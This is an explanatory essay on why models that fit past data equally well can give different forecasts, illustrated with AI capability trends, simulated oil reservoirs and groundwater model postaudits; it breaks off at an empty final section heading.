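# Why many models that fit past AI progress can disagree about the future

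## Why a good fit to the past does not settle the forecast

To make a forecast, an analyst often chooses a kind of model, adjusts its parameters until its output matches past measurements, and then runs it into the future. Petroleum engineers do this with computer simulations of oil fields, hydrologists with models of groundwater, and AI researchers with curves fitted to measurements of what AI systems can do. In all these fields, quite different models can match the same measurements about equally well and still give different forecasts.

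### A reservoir model and an AI trend

A reservoir model represents an oil or gas field as a grid of blocks. Each block has properties such as pore volume (the space in the rock that fluid can fill) and permeability (how easily fluid flows through the rock). The simulator calculates how oil, water and gas move as wells draw them out. Engineers can measure only a tiny part of the rock, so they must estimate most of these properties.

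*History matching helps validate reservoir simulation models* (Dean Rietz and Miles Palke, Oil & Gas Journal, 2001) describes the usual procedure. The engineer sets each simulated well to produce oil at the real well's recorded monthly rate, and the model calculates the pressures and the amounts of water and gas that come up with the oil. If the simulated pressures are too low, the engineer adjusts the least certain properties, perhaps the pore volume or the strength of a neighbouring aquifer, and runs the model again. Rietz and Palke consider pressures within about 5% of the measured ones a very good match. To forecast, the engineer typically fixes the pressure at each well and uses the model to calculate production.

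An exponential extrapolation of AI progress needs only two numbers, a level and a doubling time. The research organisation METR tests AI systems, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a "time horizon" for each, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a typical calculation. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Nearly two more doublings would bring the longest horizon to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

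Both numbers, like the permeabilities in the reservoir, are parameters, which are numbers in a model that nobody measures directly. Analysts set them by calibration, adjusting them until the model's output reproduces past measurements. Reservoir engineers call this history matching. To judge the match, analysts compute a misfit, a single number that measures how far the model's output lies from the observations. A common method is to divide the gap between model and measurement at each point by the typical measurement error, square the result, and add up the squares.

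Non-uniqueness means that several models or parameter values fit the same data about equally well. Measurements contain errors, so if two models differ in misfit by less than those errors would produce by chance, the data give no good reason to prefer either.

Forecasters also call a person "well calibrated" if their stated probabilities match how often events occur, so that about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance do happen. Cotra's level and doubling time came from calibration in the modeller's sense. But Cotra also gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40 hours, and only a long run of such forecasts could show whether Cotra is well calibrated in the forecaster's sense. A close fit to past data does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) warn in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* that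 narrow confidence intervals around a fitted parameter may not contain the true value at the expected rate.

Forecasts fail for other reasons too. Every candidate model may be wrong, which produces model error, the difference between reality and the best output a model could give with any parameter values. The forecaster may also be consistently biased in one direction. Non-uniqueness can occur without either problem. Even when one candidate is exactly right and the forecaster is unbiased, the data may be too thin to show which candidate it is.

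### Two curves that agree for five periods

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and, under an exponential model, doubles every period without end. Under a logistic model, it starts at the same value and grows at nearly the same rate, but growth slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. After 5 periods, the exponential model gives 32 and the logistic model gives about 31. After 10 periods, they give 1,024 and about 506, and after 15, they give 32,768 and about 970. An analyst whose data end at period 5 therefore has two models that nearly match throughout the data but differ by a factor of about 34 ten periods later.

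The equation behind the logistic curve shows why, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain. The quantity y grows at the rate k × (1 − y/L) × y, where k is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and the rest is the equation of an exponential. For a curve that starts at 1 and at first doubles every period, the solution is

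y(t) = 2ᵗ / (1 + (2ᵗ − 1)/L)

The numerator is the exponential curve, and the ceiling, L, appears only in the fraction (2ᵗ − 1)/L. After 5 periods (t = 5) with a ceiling of 1,000, that fraction is 31/1,000, so the ceiling lowers the reading by about 3%. A ceiling of 10,000 lowers it by about 0.3%.

| Period | Exponential | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
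| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 | 31,728 |

Suppose the exponential is true and each reading has a typical error of 10%. Over the first five periods, wrongly assuming a ceiling of 1,000 adds about 0.12 to the expected misfit. Measurement error alone adds about 1 per reading, or 5 in all, which is enough to hide the difference. By period 10, the wrong ceiling adds about 43, compared with 10 from measurement error, so the error is easy to detect, but by then the curves have already separated.

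That calculation held the growth rate fixed, which makes the two curves easier to tell apart, but analysts usually have to estimate the rate from the same readings. If the logistic starts by growing 2.013-fold per period instead of doubling, the faster start offsets the effect of its ceiling of 1,000 over the first five periods. The logistic then passes through 1 at the start and 32 at period 5, like the exponential, and stays within about 1.2% of it in between.

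Sandberg and colleagues note that three noise-free readings are enough to determine all three parameters of a logistic curve, but with slight noise they found that a vast range of ceilings and turning points fitted early data equally well. The same problem arises in biology. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), estimating the ceiling from early and middle data gave an extremely wide confidence region. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) reports that the first five days of observations could determine a logistic curve's growth rate but not its ceiling.

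AI measurements are far too rough to detect differences of 1% or 3%. The 95% interval that Cotra quotes for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A trend based on many such measurements is more certain than any one of them, but the newest measurements, where a change in the trend would first appear, are the least certain. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

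### Parameters, forms and causes

The table's columns with a ceiling show one model with different parameter values. More complex models can also fit the same early data with different parameter values and then give different forecasts. In the simplest epidemic model that Karami and colleagues study, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number infected grows at the rate β − γ. This rate is 0.25 per day whether β is 0.5 and γ is 0.25 per day, or β is 0.35 and γ is 0.10. If the initial number infected is also unknown, early case counts cannot distinguish the two settings. But the ratio β/γ determines how far the epidemic spreads. It is 2 in the first setting, where an unchecked epidemic would reach about 80% of the population, and 3.5 in the second, where it would reach about 97%. More early case counts would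 help less than measurements of other quantities, such as the number of people who have recovered. Karami and colleagues found that such additional measurements substantially improved the estimates in a closely related model.

Models with different mathematical forms, such as the exponential and the logistic, can also fit the same data. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve that grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. No amount of data from below that halfway point, however precise, could reveal the ceiling. An analyst who fits an ordinary logistic to such data will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but it will come from the choice of curve. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". They also cite a 1998 experiment in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit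 alone were an inadequate guide to which process had produced each series.

Analysts already disagree about which curve AI progress follows. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) finds that an S-shaped (logistic) curve fits METR's data better than METR's exponential, but notes that the comparison is not fully rigorous because the S-shaped model has more parameters. METR rejects the logistic because growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and adds that fitting only the left side of such a curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. Both of METR's points are sound, but they support different conclusions. Steady growth is evidence against a ceiling close to the present level, but it is almost no evidence for or against a ceiling a thousand times higher.

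Finally, two analysts can agree on the curve and disagree about what drives it. METR's time horizons rose exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and so did the computing power that went into AI. A plain trend treats the passage of time as the only input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead make the horizon depend on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and on better algorithms, and they assume that progress in algorithms depends in turn on the compute that developers spend on experiments. Since horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, it follows in their model that

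future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the two compute terms cancel, leaving the plain trend. The two accounts therefore give the same line for the past, so we cannot choose between them by how well that line fits the data.

Making a model more detailed does not remove the uncertainty in its forecasts. Forecasting models in the oil industry range from simple decline curves to complex simulations, and Alexandre Emerick, a reservoir engineer at the Brazilian company Petrobras, observes in JPT's *History Matching and Forecasting-2015* (2015) that uncertainty remains at every level of complexity. In JPT's *History Matching and Forecasting-2013* (2013), he described how the aim of history matching was shifting from finding the one best model to collecting many models, called an ensemble, that agree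 with both the geology and the measurements.

### Uncertainty belongs to a particular forecast

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, because a model can match the data without being true. *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) reaches the same conclusion from case histories in South Dakota, New Mexico and California. The logic is hard to fault, but it leaves open whether a model that may not be true might still be good enough for a given job, which is the test Rietz and Palke would have reviewers apply.

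When several models fit the same data, their disagreement harms only the forecasts that depend on what the data left undetermined. The two curves illustrate this. At period 6, the exponential gives 64 and the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 gives 60. The exponential passes 100 at period 6.6 and the logistic at period 6.8. For either forecast, the analyst can leave the ceiling undetermined and lose little accuracy. But with the same data and calibration, the exponential passes 1,000 just before period 10, and the logistic never does.

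Rietz and Palke's Oil & Gas Journal article gives a similar example from reservoir modeling. In a gas field drained by vertical wells, changing the vertical permeability may barely affect the model's fit to past production. Uncertainty about that permeability then has little effect on a forecast for the same wells. But if the company plans to add horizontal wells, vertical permeability may greatly affect both production rates and total recovery, and the production history helps little in estimating it.

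According to the documentation for PEST, a widely used calibration program, the more a prediction draws on the same information as the past measurements, the less it suffers from wrong parameter values. For some predictions, a model only needs to replicate the past well, but for others calibration can do harm. If the simulator has a defect, calibration can push parameters to false values that compensate for it, which causes errors in predictions that depend on those parameters.

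METR's time horizon analysis treats the average time that humans needed for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with those times uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all task times by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error hardly affects a forecast of how many doublings will come in the next two years, but it could shift the forecast date for a month-long horizon by about eight months, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings and the original trend doubles every seven months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people timed on the harder tasks were more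 skilled, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

### When conditions change

Horizontal wells spoil the forecast because they make production depend on a property that had hardly mattered before. Changes in conditions often have this effect. Models that disagree about what drives a system can give the same answers as long as the drivers keep moving together as they did in the past, but their answers diverge once one driver departs from that pattern.

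Compute is such a driver. If its growth rate halves, the plain trend still has time horizons doubling every seven months, which multiplies them by about 11 in two years. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the doubling time stretches to 14 months, and time horizons grow by a factor of only about 3.3 in two years. They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. On the plain trend, AI systems complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029. In the compute-driven model, they reach that level in 2033, and they reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the plain trend. These delays depend on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck in research. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research without needing more compute. Anyone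 who expects one can explain the same past progress with a different model, which predicts much earlier dates.

Conditions can also change without any outside event, because growth reaches a group that behaves differently. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion in two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%, each with its own immunity and incubation period. Two quite different settings of those numbers produced the same curve of cases for 18 days and sharply diverging curves after that. They make the same point about new technologies, whose early sales come from enthusiasts. If later buyers behave differently, nobody can tell from early sales where the market will level off.

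A good fit supports a forecast better when the past record already contains some of the new conditions. Oil companies often inject water to push out more oil, and Rietz and Palke would place high confidence in a forecast of field-wide injection if the field had already had a pilot project and the model had reproduced its results reasonably well. They would have less confidence without a pilot. Whitfill and colleagues looked for something similar in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. Within each family, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as their account requires. After they allowed each model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The relationship flattened somewhat at the top, and with only two families,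 they did not treat the result as decisive.

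## A simulated oil reservoir with three unknowns

Engineers never learn the true permeability of every block in a real oil field, so when a model that matches the field's history forecasts badly, they can only infer why. A group at Imperial College London avoided this problem by inventing a reservoir. They chose the properties of the rock, ran a simulator to produce a "measured" history, and then tried to recover the properties from that history as if they did not know them. Other researchers call this invented reservoir the Imperial College fault model, or IC Fault model. Anyone who uses it can check a match or a forecast against the truth.

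### The reservoir and the test

The model is a vertical slice through six layers of rock, in which poor sand alternates with good sand. One well injects water, and another produces oil along with whatever water reaches it. A vertical fault runs halfway between the wells. It is a break along which the rock on one side has slipped relative to the other. The three unknowns are the vertical distance of the slip, called the fault's throw, and the permeabilities of the good sand and the poor sand.

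Under Darcy's law, the rate of flow is proportional to the rock's permeability for a given fluid, pressure difference and shape of rock, as Kathrada (2009) explains in *Uncertainty Evaluation of Reservoir Simulation Models using Particle Swarms and Hierarchical Clustering*. Christie's *Multi-Objective Optimisation Techniques in Reservoir Simulation* gives the true values as a throw of 10.4 feet and permeabilities of about 1.3 millidarcies for the poor sand and 132 for the good sand. So under the same pressure difference, oil flows about a hundred times faster through the good sand.

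The throw determines which layers face each other across the fault. As it grows, a good layer on one side slides past a poor layer on the other, then a good one, then perhaps another poor one. The easy route between the wells probably narrows and widens again, so quite different throws could produce similar flows.

Carter, Ballester, Tavassoli and King describe their test in a conference paper published in *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output* (Hanson and Hemez, 2005). They let the throw range from 0 to 60 feet, the good sand's permeability from 100 to 200 millidarcies, and the poor sand's from 0 to 50. The history consisted of three years of monthly rates for oil production, water production and water injection, which gave 108 numbers for finding three unknowns. The forecast covered years 4 to 10. The candidate models had the same physics and grid as the true reservoir, and the researchers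 added no errors to the measurements.

They measured misfit with the formula

misfit = (1/36) × Σ |simulated rate − true rate| / 2σ

where the sum runs over all three rates in all 36 months, and σ is the typical measurement error, which they took to be 1%. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gets every rate wrong by 1% scores 1.5. For the forecast they used the same formula with seven later points in time.

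To find models with a low misfit, the group used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of parameter settings, combines them into new ones and discards weak ones. It kept 50 settings at a time and generated 7,000 models in all. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (Garbuno-Inigo, DiazDelaO and Zuev, 2020) describes a larger collection of 159,661 stored runs, with parameter values drawn at random from the whole range. Even that many runs cover three dimensions thinly. A box around the true values that is 1 foot wide in throw, 0.2 millidarcies wide in the poor sand's permeability and 4 millidarcies wide in the good sand's would contain, on average, less than half a run.

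### Good matches with the wrong throw

Plotting the misfit for every combination of parameter values gives what engineers call the misfit surface. They would like it to be a single bowl with the true values at the bottom. In *An analysis of history matching errors*, Tavassoli, Carter and King (2005) studied a reservoir of this kind by varying one unknown at a time and holding the other two fixed. In the conference paper, the same three researchers and Ballester searched all three unknowns together and found several separate bowls.

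| Model | Throw (feet) | Match to years 1–3 | Match to years 4–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reservoir | 10.4 | Best | Good |
| False match | 0–8 | Fairly good | None of substance |
| False match | 30–38 | Fairly good, and easiest to find | None of substance |
| False match | 40–45 | Fairly good | None of substance |

The false match that searches found most easily has a throw about three times too large. The group also mapped the misfit for small throws, from about 3.5 to 6 feet, and poor-sand permeabilities of about 1.4 to 1.9 millidarcies, using the best-fitting good-sand permeability at each point. Every throw on that map is at least a third too small and every poor-sand permeability is too high, yet the misfit falls as low as about 0.28. By the formula, the simulated rates at that misfit differ from the true ones by about 0.2% on average.

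Measurement errors would easily hide a gap of that size. If the record had contained real errors of 1%, the true model would have scored about 1.2, and a false model with gaps of 0.2% spread evenly over the record would have scored only about 0.02 more. Those scores would give an engineer no good reason to prefer the true model.

The group then calibrated the model to years 4 to 10 instead, to see which parameter values would have forecast those years. The false matches all disappeared, leaving only the true model.

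The candidate models had exactly the right physics, and the true reservoir was among those the search could have chosen, so a better simulator would not have fixed the problem. A better search would have helped, but only because the data had no errors and the true model therefore fit best. That model sat in a narrow region of good fits that earlier searches had struggled to find, while the region at 30 to 38 feet was wide, so an engineer who stops at the first good match will probably stop there. Later researchers designed sampling methods to cover all the regions of good fits, including the method in *Population MCMC methods for history matching and uncertainty quantification* (2012).

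### A change of one percent in the rock

In a further experiment, the group introduced a very small model error. They randomly changed the permeability and porosity of each block in the true reservoir by at most 1%, but kept the layers in the candidate models perfectly uniform. Real rock that a geologist would call uniform varies much more than that.

The model that best matched the first three years now had a throw of about 32 feet. Models with the true parameter values matched much less well, and an engineer could easily have dismissed them. The best match again failed to forecast years 4 to 10. Some other models forecast those years somewhat better, but none had the true parameter values. One had roughly the right throw but the wrong permeabilities.

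The two experiments went wrong in different ways. With perfect physics, the true model still matched the history best, but the group could settle for a wrong one that fitted almost as well. Even a perfect search would have led to the wrong model when the physics was slightly wrong. The group found no way in either case to tell from the history alone which of the well-matched models would forecast well.

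It is harder to say how badly the false models forecast, because the paper gives no forecast errors in barrels or percentages. The group instead plotted exp(−misfit/0.15), a score that equals 1 for a perfect model. A forecast wrong by 1% on every rate would score about 0.00005 and be as invisible on the plot as one wrong by 50%. The paper therefore establishes that the false models lose their accuracy after year 3, but not how much they lose, which a company deciding whether to drill another well would need to know. The title of the conference paper says the calibrated model has "no predictive value". Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006) changed "no" to "poor" when they published the work in a journal as *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, and "poor" suits the evidence better.

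### When the water arrives

Tabassum Tinni's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models* (Imperial College, 2020), supervised by King, examined how closely the quality of a match and the quality of a forecast are related in general, which a few false matches cannot show. It began with the IC Fault model and moved on to two-dimensional reservoirs whose permeability varied at random. The permeabilities followed a log-normal distribution, in which most values are moderate and a few are very high. Tabassum Tinni could make the rock more or less uneven by widening or narrowing the distribution. One reservoir, the base case, stood in for the truth, and the others served as models of it.

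How well a model's match to the history predicted the quality of its forecast depended on how uneven the rock was, on the lengths of the history and the forecast, and above all on water breakthrough, when injected water first reaches the producing well. If breakthrough came within the history period in both the base case and the model, the forecast was generally good. Otherwise, a model that closely matched the history could still forecast poorly. Over some forecast periods, even a model with a moderately bad match forecast well.

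A plausible physical reason is that, until water arrives, the producing well gives little information about how fast the water is travelling through the most permeable rock. Two models can therefore predict the same years of nearly pure oil but different dates for the water's arrival, after which their predicted oil rates diverge. The breakthrough date is much like the ceiling in a logistic curve, since it hardly affects the early data but largely determines what follows.

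Tabassum Tinni also fitted curves to predict how quickly a forecast goes from good to very poor. They relate the quality of the match to the ratio of the two breakthrough times, with a different curve for each degree of unevenness. The thesis tested a three-dimensional reservoir with five layers, at only two degrees of unevenness, and found the same general pattern but different numbers. An engineer could not apply the curves to another field, but could apply the simpler rule about breakthrough, because the field's records and the model's output both show whether water has arrived. That makes the rule more useful than a misfit score alone, although it holds only "generally".

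### Is the fault model a special case?

Alternating layers and a movable fault make this reservoir unusually difficult, and people choose it as a test for that reason, so results from it are weak evidence about the average oil field. Kathrada describes it as a benchmark because of its difficult landscape. Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues had trouble with it even when they tried to match only three numbers instead of the full history. They trained a fast statistical approximation of the simulator on 60 runs, added 30 more at each stage, and repeated the procedure 50 times, but the approximation never became good at reproducing the oil rate in month 36.

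The test also leaves out information that a real engineer would have. The two wells are on opposite sides of the fault, so if the layers are otherwise level, comparing their depths in the two wells would give a direct estimate of the throw. An estimate accurate to within 10 feet would rule out the false matches at 30 feet and above, but not all of those between 0 and 8 feet, which are close to the true value.

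In other respects the fault model is easier than a real field. It has three unknowns, while models of real fields have dozens or thousands. Its measurements are exact, and in the main experiment its physics is right. Carter's group saw nothing in their analysis that seemed unique to this reservoir, and they doubted that more measurements would necessarily solve the problem. Those were judgments that have to be tested on other reservoirs.

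Tabassum Tinni's random reservoirs supply some of it, as does a master's project that Carter supervised. *Construction of the Midge History Match Model* (Wahab, 2010) describes the project, which used a simplified version of a model that BP had built for a real reservoir, with 25,200 cells, six wells and 18 regions, each with uniform properties. Wahab treated one version as the truth and generated more than 300 others, mostly by changing the porosity (the share of the rock that is empty space) or permeability of a region, one or two properties at a time. The first 4,000 days were the history and the next 6,000 were the forecast. Several models matched the history well but gave different forecasts, though Wahab did not vary the throw of a fault.

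This is modest support, because the "measurements" came from a simulator, as they had in the fault model, and two of the original researchers supervised the follow-up studies at the same college. Wahab also suggests narrowing down the best models by comparing their forecasts. That works in a simulation, where the experimenter already knows what will happen, but an engineer at a real field would have to wait to find out.

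Many engineers had assumed that a carefully calibrated model must have some predictive value, and that if it has none, the remedy is finer resolution or more complete physics. The fault model is a counterexample, and even a contrived counterexample is enough to show that this assumption does not always hold. But it doesn't show how often real models fail in this way, or how large their errors are. To learn that, researchers need to compare forecasts of real sites with later measurements. Hydrologists have collected both for a number of aquifers.

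## Groundwater models checked against what happened later

In a postaudit, hydrologists compare a forecast with what later happened. When a forecast for a real aquifer is wrong, the model may have been wrong, or the forecaster may have misjudged how much water people would pump. A 1988 classroom exercise removed the guesswork about the future, so any forecast error came from the models.

### Nine groups and one invented aquifer

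The hydrologist Freyberg asked nine groups of graduate students to calibrate a model of an aquifer that existed only in a computer. Hunt, Fienen and White (2019) describe the exercise and repeat it with modern software in *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” After 30 Years*. Water soaked in evenly from above, which hydrologists call recharge, and left through six pumping wells, a river and the southern edge, with nothing changing over time.

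The students had far more information than a working hydrologist usually gets. They knew the aquifer's outline, the conditions at its edges, the pumping rate of every well and how water passed between the river and the ground. They also had error-free water levels from 16 observation wells. They did not know the recharge rate, and they knew the aquifer's thickness only at the wells. They mainly had to estimate the hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water flows through the ground, in each of 705 grid cells.

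They then had to forecast what the water levels in the six pumping wells would be after engineers lined the river bed, making it a hundred times harder for water to pass through. Freyberg judged the groups on these forecasts, on how close their conductivities came to the true ones, and on how few model runs they used, but not directly on how closely they fit the measured water levels.

The groups calibrated their models by trial and error, in 15 to 38 runs. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was between 0.06 and 0.37 metres for the measured levels, but between 1.26 and 7.96 metres for the forecasts. Freyberg found no relationship between how well a group calibrated its model and how well it forecast, though nine groups are too few to rule out a weak one. The group with the best forecast had divided the aquifer into a few zones of uniform conductivity. The group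 with the worst forecast had adjusted the conductivity cell by cell and fit the measured levels more closely than any other group.

### The same aquifer thirty years later

Hunt and colleagues rebuilt the aquifer and calibrated models of it automatically with PEST. They began with a very simple model that had a flat base, one conductivity for the whole aquifer and one recharge rate. They started PEST from four pairs of values and got four different answers that fitted the measured levels equally well. The conductivities ranged from 9.4 to 13.2 metres per day, although the true average was 6.7, and the recharge rates were 1.7 to 2.3 times too high.

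The ratio of conductivity to recharge, however, differed by less than 3% among the four answers. More recharge raises the water table, and higher conductivity lowers it by letting water drain away faster, so water levels constrain the ratio much better than they constrain either value. The modellers had 16 measurements and only two parameters, but Hunt and colleagues point out that no number of extra water-level measurements would separate conductivity from recharge.

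The forecast depended on the separate values. In the rebuilt aquifer, about 63% of the outflow went through the river. While the riverbed let water through easily, nearby water levels probably depended little on how much water passed through it. After the bed was lined, water levels had to rise until they forced the water out through the lined bed or along the aquifer to its southern edge, and a model with twice the true recharge had far too much water to force out.

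| Model | Error on measured levels (m) | Error on forecasts (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Student groups, 1988 | 0.06–0.37 | 1.26–7.96 |
| One conductivity, water levels only | 0.48–0.49 | 2.52–4.11 |
| One conductivity, held near a preferred value | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| One conductivity, plus one flow measurement | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 70 conductivities, flow measurement, preference for uniform ground | 0.00 | 0.29–0.30 |
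| 70 conductivities, flow measurement, no preference | 0.00 | 1.32 |
| True conductivities and recharge, flat base | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Automatic calibration alone did not help, since none of the four answers gave a forecast as good as the best student group's. The forecast improved when Hunt and colleagues added general knowledge of the ground. They imagined that the students had analysed the pumping at one well and inferred a conductivity of about 5 metres per day, then penalized departures from that value (Tikhonov regularization). The fit became slightly worse, but the forecast error fell below 1 metre. The researchers already knew that the true value at that well was 5.62, though, so real students might have chosen a less helpful number.

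A single measurement of flow near the downstream end of the aquifer worked slightly better, bringing the estimated recharge within 0.2% of the truth, because a flow depends on the amount of water and not only on the ratio. Freyberg's students had no such measurement. Much of the improvement since 1988 therefore came from better data, so the comparison is not a fair test of new software against old.

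Hunt and colleagues got their best calibrated forecasts by letting the conductivity vary at 70 points while penalizing differences between them. When they removed that penalty, PEST produced an even closer fit, but with conductivities from 0.9 to 32.5 metres per day, far outside the true range of 2.6 to 10.4. The forecast error more than quadrupled. The measurements contained no errors, but the modellers knew where the base of the aquifer lay only at the wells and had estimated it elsewhere. The fitted conductivities could compensate for mistakes in those estimates, for example by being too low where the model's aquifer was too thick.

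Hunt and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters matters less than how the modeller constrains them, although Freyberg's results had seemed to favour models with few parameters. The model in the table's last row, which had the true conductivities and recharge but a flat base, fitted the measured levels worse than any student group's model but forecast better than every other model in the table. The flat base was a small error in the model's structure, but it made the true parameter values look like a poor match, as happened with the simulated oil reservoir.

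The simplest model's stated uncertainty was also misleading. Hunt and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for each of the six forecasts. With one conductivity, three of the true levels fell outside their intervals; with 70, all six fell inside. The calculation treats anything the modeller has fixed as perfectly known, so using one conductivity implicitly assumes, with certainty, that the ground is the same everywhere.

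### Forty years of data in central Arizona

By the 1960s, farmers in central Arizona were pumping groundwater from more than 4,000 irrigation wells, far faster than nature replaced it. *Electrical-Analog Analysis of Ground-Water Depletion in Central Arizona* (Anderson, 1968) describes a model that the US Geological Survey (USGS) built to forecast how far water levels would fall. The model was a physical electrical network in which resistors represented the ground's resistance to flow, capacitors its capacity to store water, and voltage the water level. Anderson imitated pumping by drawing current out of the network.

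At first, the model was wrong in about half of the area. Anderson left the pumping record and the map of the ground's resistance unchanged and adjusted the storage coefficient, which is the depth of water the ground releases for each foot the water level falls. Most of the area kept the original value of 0.19, but Anderson lowered it to 0.15 or 0.10 in places with finer or cemented ground. Simulated levels fell too far near the Gila River, and either a wrong storage coefficient or a missing source of water could have caused this. Anderson added water because the land there had once been waterlogged and pumping had since reduced its natural losses.

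With these changes, the model reproduced the water levels for 1923–42, 1923–52 and 1923–64, and Anderson called it "a valid representation of the actual hydrologic system". The three periods overlap and all come from the record Anderson had used for calibration, so they were not an independent test. Anderson then assumed that pumping would stay at 3.2 million acre-feet a year (about 3.9 cubic kilometres) and forecast that the water table would fall by an average of about 50 feet from 1964 to 1974.

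Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared the predicted changes with measurements from 77 wells for 1965–74 and found them poorly correlated. The model had overstated the declines by 73 feet on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet. The average error was larger than the average decline Anderson had forecast for the region, although the 77 wells may not have been typical of the region.

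Konikow found that the error in assumed total pumping was large enough to explain the average error of 73 feet. But the largest errors in pumping and the largest errors in water level occurred in different places. Konikow therefore suspected that the model was also at fault, perhaps because it represented a three-dimensional aquifer in two dimensions or left out land subsidence. Clay layers release water as they compact, and a model without subsidence omits that water.

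The average squared error is roughly 73² + 47², or 7,500 square feet, and the shared error of 73 feet accounts for about 71% of it. If using the correct pumping total had removed all of the shared error, the typical error would have fallen from 87 feet to 47, which is still close to the average decline in the forecast. This division is only approximate, because the wrong pumping total could explain the shared error without being its only cause.

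Anderson correctly warned that the predicted declines would probably be too large, because pumping from greater depths costs more and farmers would probably pump less. Anderson also said the two-dimensional design was probably the most important simplification. But the maps gave a single depth for each place, with no adjustment for either problem. The scenario was deliberately simple, so a planner who read the maps as the most likely outcome would have had a biased forecast.

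### Wrong pumping or a wrong model

An analyst can separate the two kinds of error by rerunning the old model with the pumping that actually took place. Any large error that remains comes from the model, unless the records are poor. Reichard and Meadows (1992), in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, took nearly this approach for the upper Coachella Valley, the desert basin around Palm Springs, California.

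The valley's models had matched the past well. USGS's *Analog model study of the ground-water basin of the Upper Coachella Valley* (1974) described an early version as "verified" once it approximated the historical changes in water level. Swain's 1978 model built on that one. Swain calibrated it on data from 1936–68 and then compared it with measurements from 1968–74. Local agencies had begun to refill the aquifer with water from the Colorado River, and Swain made forecasts with and without this supply. According to the USGS, the forecast with refilling assumed that the supply would rise to 61,200 acre-feet a year by 1990, but the agencies diverted 252,000 acre-feet in 1985 and 298,000 in 1986.

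No calibration could have anticipated that, so Reichard and Meadows entered the actual amounts, along with estimates of actual pumping. They also replaced the constant water level at the model's southeastern edge, where levels had been falling by 1 to 3 feet a year. The model then performed reasonably well through 1984 at most of the wells they compared. But in 1985 and 1986, the real water table near the refilling ponds rose by hundreds of feet, and the simulated one rose considerably more.

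They saw three possible reasons. Water might flow away through the ground more easily than in the model, less water might have reached the aquifer than they had assumed, or the model's storage coefficient might be too low. Correcting any of these would reduce the simulated rise, so they could not identify the cause from the mismatch alone. After trying a thicker aquifer and a smaller supply, they concluded that they had to raise the storage coefficient in the area from 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15. If no water flowed sideways, adding one foot of water would raise the water table by 50 feet at the old value and by only 7 to 10 feet at the new ones. The old value had caused little visible error while the agencies were adding much less water.

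Reichard and Meadows still found errors in the inputs, because Swain had estimated natural inflow from years that were drier than 1979 to 1986. But supplying the true quantities of river water did not correct the forecast. Horizontal wells pose the same problem in a gas field, and USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* warns that new or increased demands on an aquifer can also cause it.

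Other postaudits found different causes of error. In Avra Valley, also in Arizona, water levels in 1985 differed from an earlier forecast by as much as 50 to 100 feet. USGS's *Postaudit of head and transmissivity estimates and ground-water flow models* (1996) attributes these errors to wrong assumptions about where water would be pumped, since the forecasters had estimated the total correctly. In a North Dakota case, the model itself was wrong. Its builders expected leakage from the aquifer above to replace 98–99% of the water pumped from the Sundre aquifer. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* puts the actual share at 33%, with much of the rest flowing in sideways. A handful of postaudits cannot establish which kind of error is more common, especially since hydrologists may be more likely to revisit forecasts that went wrong.

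### Useful without being validated

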